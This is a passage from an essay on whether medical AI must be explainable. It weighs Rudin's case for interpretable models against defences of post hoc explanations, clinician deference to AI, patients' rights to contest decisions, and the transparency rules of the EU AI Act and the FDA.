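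The argument from incomplete specification is strongest for audits, where an explanation can suggest what to test next. The two sides agree about this use more than their papers' titles suggest. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers can use rough explanations to generate hypotheses and improve a system. Theunissen and Browning say that such explanations are often most useful to engineers, who can catch gross errors with them. The COVID-19 audit used heat maps to decide which features to test.

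### Whether to replace the black box

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her first premise is that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box.

An explanation's errors could be concentrated in the patients for whom they matter most. Suppose a short list of rules, meant to explain an X-ray network, gives the same answers as the network on 95% of films. Out of 1,000 films, the two differ on 50. If 20 of the 1,000 show an untreated collapsed lung, the rules could misrepresent the network's answer on all 20 and still agree with it on 95% of all films.

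Rudin's second premise is that interpretable models need not be less accurate than black boxes. According to Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, she argues that they can generally match neural networks when the data consist of meaningful variables, as many medical records do. Developers who can understand a model may also find and correct problems in their data, which can make the next version more accurate than the black box. She would allow a black box in high-stakes decisions only if developers had shown that no interpretable model could match it.

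The evidence on hospital records supports Rudin, since the model made of curves did as well as two black boxes on the pneumonia data. The question is harder for images. Babic and colleagues say that requiring interpretable models would essentially mean giving up deep learning, the use of many-layered networks, and they expect this to reduce accuracy in tasks such as image recognition. Rudin and her co-author Joanna Radin reply that several teams have made image networks more interpretable without losing much accuracy. They suggest that an interpretable model may always be possible and that researchers haven't tried hard enough to find one.

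That is a conjecture, and existing designs such as the concept bottleneck are only partly interpretable. For X-ray tools, the most reasonable version of Rudin's rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to build an interpretable version of the tool and report how much accuracy it lost. Few people could object to that except on grounds of cost.

An interpretable model is easier to audit, but that helps only if someone carries out the audit. Users may wait a long time for an independent test, as they did with Epic's first sepsis alarm.

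### Whether a rough explanation helps the doctor

Babic and colleagues object most strongly to requiring post hoc explanations before medical AI can be sold. In the method they describe, a second algorithm learns to imitate the black box's outputs, so the reasons it gives may differ from the real causes of those outputs. A doctor who reads them may feel more confident without understanding the model any better, which they call "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, even though the image looks the same.

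This criticism applies less to some methods, such as heat maps based on gradients, which come from the network's own calculation rather than from an imitation of it.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a related criticism in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Oakden-Rayner had earlier helped to discover the chest-drain fault. The paper distinguishes an explanation from a justification. Even a perfect account of how a model reached its answer would not show that the doctor should accept the answer. For example, a map may correctly show that the network used a shadow in the left lung, but the doctor still has to judge whether the shadow is pneumonia.

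Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, concede that post-hoc explanations are approximate but deny that this makes them useless. Doctors often give reasons for a diagnosis that don't match how they actually reached it, and their colleagues still find the reasons helpful. Scientists also learn from simplified models that are literally false. In one study cited in the paper, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. In another, by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw heat maps. With the heat maps, they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

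This is evidence that heat maps can help with a model's scattered mistakes, but it does not show that they expose a shortcut. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring accept that explanations may not reliably expose shortcuts. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians deliberately biased models, heat maps recovered little of the lost accuracy. The defenders also mention studies finding that some explanation methods have produced reassuring results for untrained networks, and that explanations with no real content can increase people's trust about as much as genuine ones.

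The comparison with human reasons also leaves out that a colleague can answer a follow-up question. And while one doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients, a fault in a popular product can affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, so it's reasonable to demand more evidence about the product.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring suggest ways to make doctors less likely to defer to the AI, such as a 30-second wait or a requirement to record their own judgment first. But in the Milan mammogram experiment, radiologists who judged first still changed many correct answers to match a wrong rating. A hospital would have to test such a measure with its own doctors before relying on it.

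### Accuracy in a doctor's hands

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard offer another argument against the case for accuracy. Even an accurate model benefits patients only if clinicians use its answers well. Clinicians may reject good advice after seeing the model make a minor mistake, and are more likely to do so when they find the model opaque. They may also want different things from it. In a study of pathologists, some wanted the AI to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to interpret themselves.

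A less accurate model could therefore lead to better decisions. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the model is right, *r* the share of those in which the clinician also ends up right, and *w* the share of the model's mistakes that the clinician corrects. The clinician's overall accuracy is:

$$A = a\,r + (1-a)\,w$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a black box is right in 90% of cases, and that clinicians accept 97% of its correct answers and correct 30% of its mistakes. The clinicians are then right in 90.3% of cases. With an interpretable model that was right in 87% of cases, they would do equally well if they accepted correct answers at the same rate and corrected about 45% of its mistakes.

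So the argument depends on how much better clinicians become at correcting mistakes. The experiments with heat maps can't settle this, because the model behind a heat map is still a black box. A direct test would give clinicians an interpretable model and a more accurate black box for the same patients. Until someone runs this test for a particular task, London's side can fairly say that the loss of accuracy is certain and the benefit is not. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that a hospital should not assume the most accurate model is best for patients, though they don't reject black boxes altogether.

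Theunissen and Browning think that doctors need a different sort of explanation, which they call institutional. It would cover what the designers wanted the system to do, which patients they tested it on, how they worked with clinicians, and when they will audit it again. A heat map or an accuracy score means little to a doctor who doesn't know these things. One of their examples is Google's program for detecting eye disease caused by diabetes, which was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit images. Nurses in clinics often had blurry or badly lit images, which the program handled poorly or could not read. A statement of the image quality the program needed could have warned clinics about this, but an explanation of its answer for a single patient would not have.

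They apply the same reasoning to the asthma case, arguing that doctors needed to know the model assumed each patient would get the usual care. They doubt that an interpretable model would have helped, since it would only have listed asthma as an important factor. Their doubt seems too pessimistic, since a readable rule made the original researchers suspicious.

An institution also can't disclose a fault it doesn't know about, and a company has an interest in describing its product favorably. Epic's own accuracy figures for its sepsis alarm, for example, were well above what independent researchers found. Theunissen and Browning propose making regular audits part of the explanation, along with a frank statement of what remains uncertain. They point out that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals had some reason to use an untested program from Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate,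 because the alternatives were also poor. Eight months later, doctors knew much more about the disease, and using the program without an independent test was harder to defend.

This information is probably more useful for a decision about one patient than a heat map of what the network used. A doctor who knows that the tool misses three in ten collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain has a good reason to order another scan for a breathless patient, whatever the heat map shows. Durán and Jongsma also expect doctors to understand the input data and its quality, and to judge whether the output is reasonable, though not to become programmers.

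All this assumes that a clinician reviews the answer. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. A tool that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist would count as acting on its own. But doctors tend to defer to AI, so having one check the answer makes less difference than it seems to.

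### What a patient needs to contest a decision

A patient can often dispute a diagnosis without an explanation of how the network reached it. For example, a second X-ray or a CT scan can show whether a lung has collapsed. Explanations matter more when no test can settle the dispute.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates kidney damage to decide which patients get dialysis when there are too few machines. A scan can show how damaged a kidney is but not who ought to have priority. A patient who is refused a machine needs to know the rule and the facts that went into it. Babic and colleagues doubt the value of post hoc explanations, but they want interpretable models for such decisions, even if those models are somewhat less accurate.

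An approximate explanation could mislead a patient who appeals. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring describe a manager who rejects a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried about losing influence. Finding more money would not change the manager's mind. Similarly, a dialysis patient who was told that a blood test decided the matter might bring a corrected result and still be refused, because the model had relied mostly on age. Rudin's argument is most persuasive here, because eligibility rules usually depend on a fairly small number of named variables and the patient needs the actual rule.

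Treatment recommendations fall somewhere between diagnosis and rationing. Véliz and colleagues imagine a black box that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The patient and doctor can't tell whether the program ranks a longer life above freedom from pain, or whether its ranking matches the patient's priorities. Véliz and colleagues think this could undermine informed consent. Durán and Jongsma reply that a lack of choice is the real threat to the patient's freedom. They argue that the program should offer several suitable treatments, and that the doctor should explain the risks and ask what matters to the patient.

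Offering a list helps, but someone still has to decide how the program orders it. Much of the problem would disappear if developers disclosed what they had trained the program to maximize, such as years of survival, which they can do even for a black box. Theunissen and Browning describe a friend of one of them who had finished grueling chemotherapy when a program predicted that another round would make the cancer less likely to return. The staff pressed her to accept, but could not tell her how developers had trained the program, which cancers it was most reliable for, or when anyone had last evaluated it. She could have used all of this without knowing anything about the program's internal calculations.

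The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues for a stronger right, under which organizations must be able to justify any algorithmic decision that affects a person's well-being, rights or opportunities. Human minds are opaque too, but courts and review boards make people state their reasons in public. Defenders of black boxes can answer that clinical trials and regulators provide public reasons for allowing a tool. That answer is convincing for a diagnostic tool that has passed a good trial, but it does not give someone refused dialysis the reasons for the refusal.

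### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act has separate rules that roughly match the three purposes. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it properly. Makers must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. This information is close to the institutional explanation that Theunissen and Browning want, and it would also help an auditor. The article does not require every system to be interpretable or to produce a heat map.

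Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines. But a doctor who is allowed to overrule a tool may still not notice when to do so.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organization bases the decision on a high-risk system listed in the Act and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The list includes programs that public authorities use to decide eligibility for health care and programs that sort emergency patients by urgency. Most X-ray tools are high-risk because they are medical devices, not because they are on this list, so Article 86 does not normally cover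 them. The law therefore gives the clearest right to an explanation in disputes about access to care, where the philosophical case is also strongest.

Hospitals and patients will have to wait for these protections. A postponement in July 2026 moved the start of Articles 13 and 14 to December 2, 2027 for systems on the list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The part of the Act containing Article 86 had a general starting date of August 2, 2026, but the article depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, so patients probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

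Under American law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, advises developers to make this review possible by explaining the software's method in plain language, describing the data behind it and the results of clinical testing, and pointing out when important patient information is missing.

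The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images. An X-ray tool is still a medical device however well its maker explains it, and the FDA can ask for evidence that it works. A program that recommends treatment based on written records can be sold without FDA review if it gives an explanation that a doctor can check. Babic and colleagues warn against requiring explanations as a condition of sale, but accepting them in place of FDA review carries a different risk, because the doctor becomes the main safeguard. A doctor might catch a recommendation that openly treated asthma as a reason to send a pneumonia patient home, but would have little chance of catching one based on a list of sensible-looking factors whose weights came from bad data.
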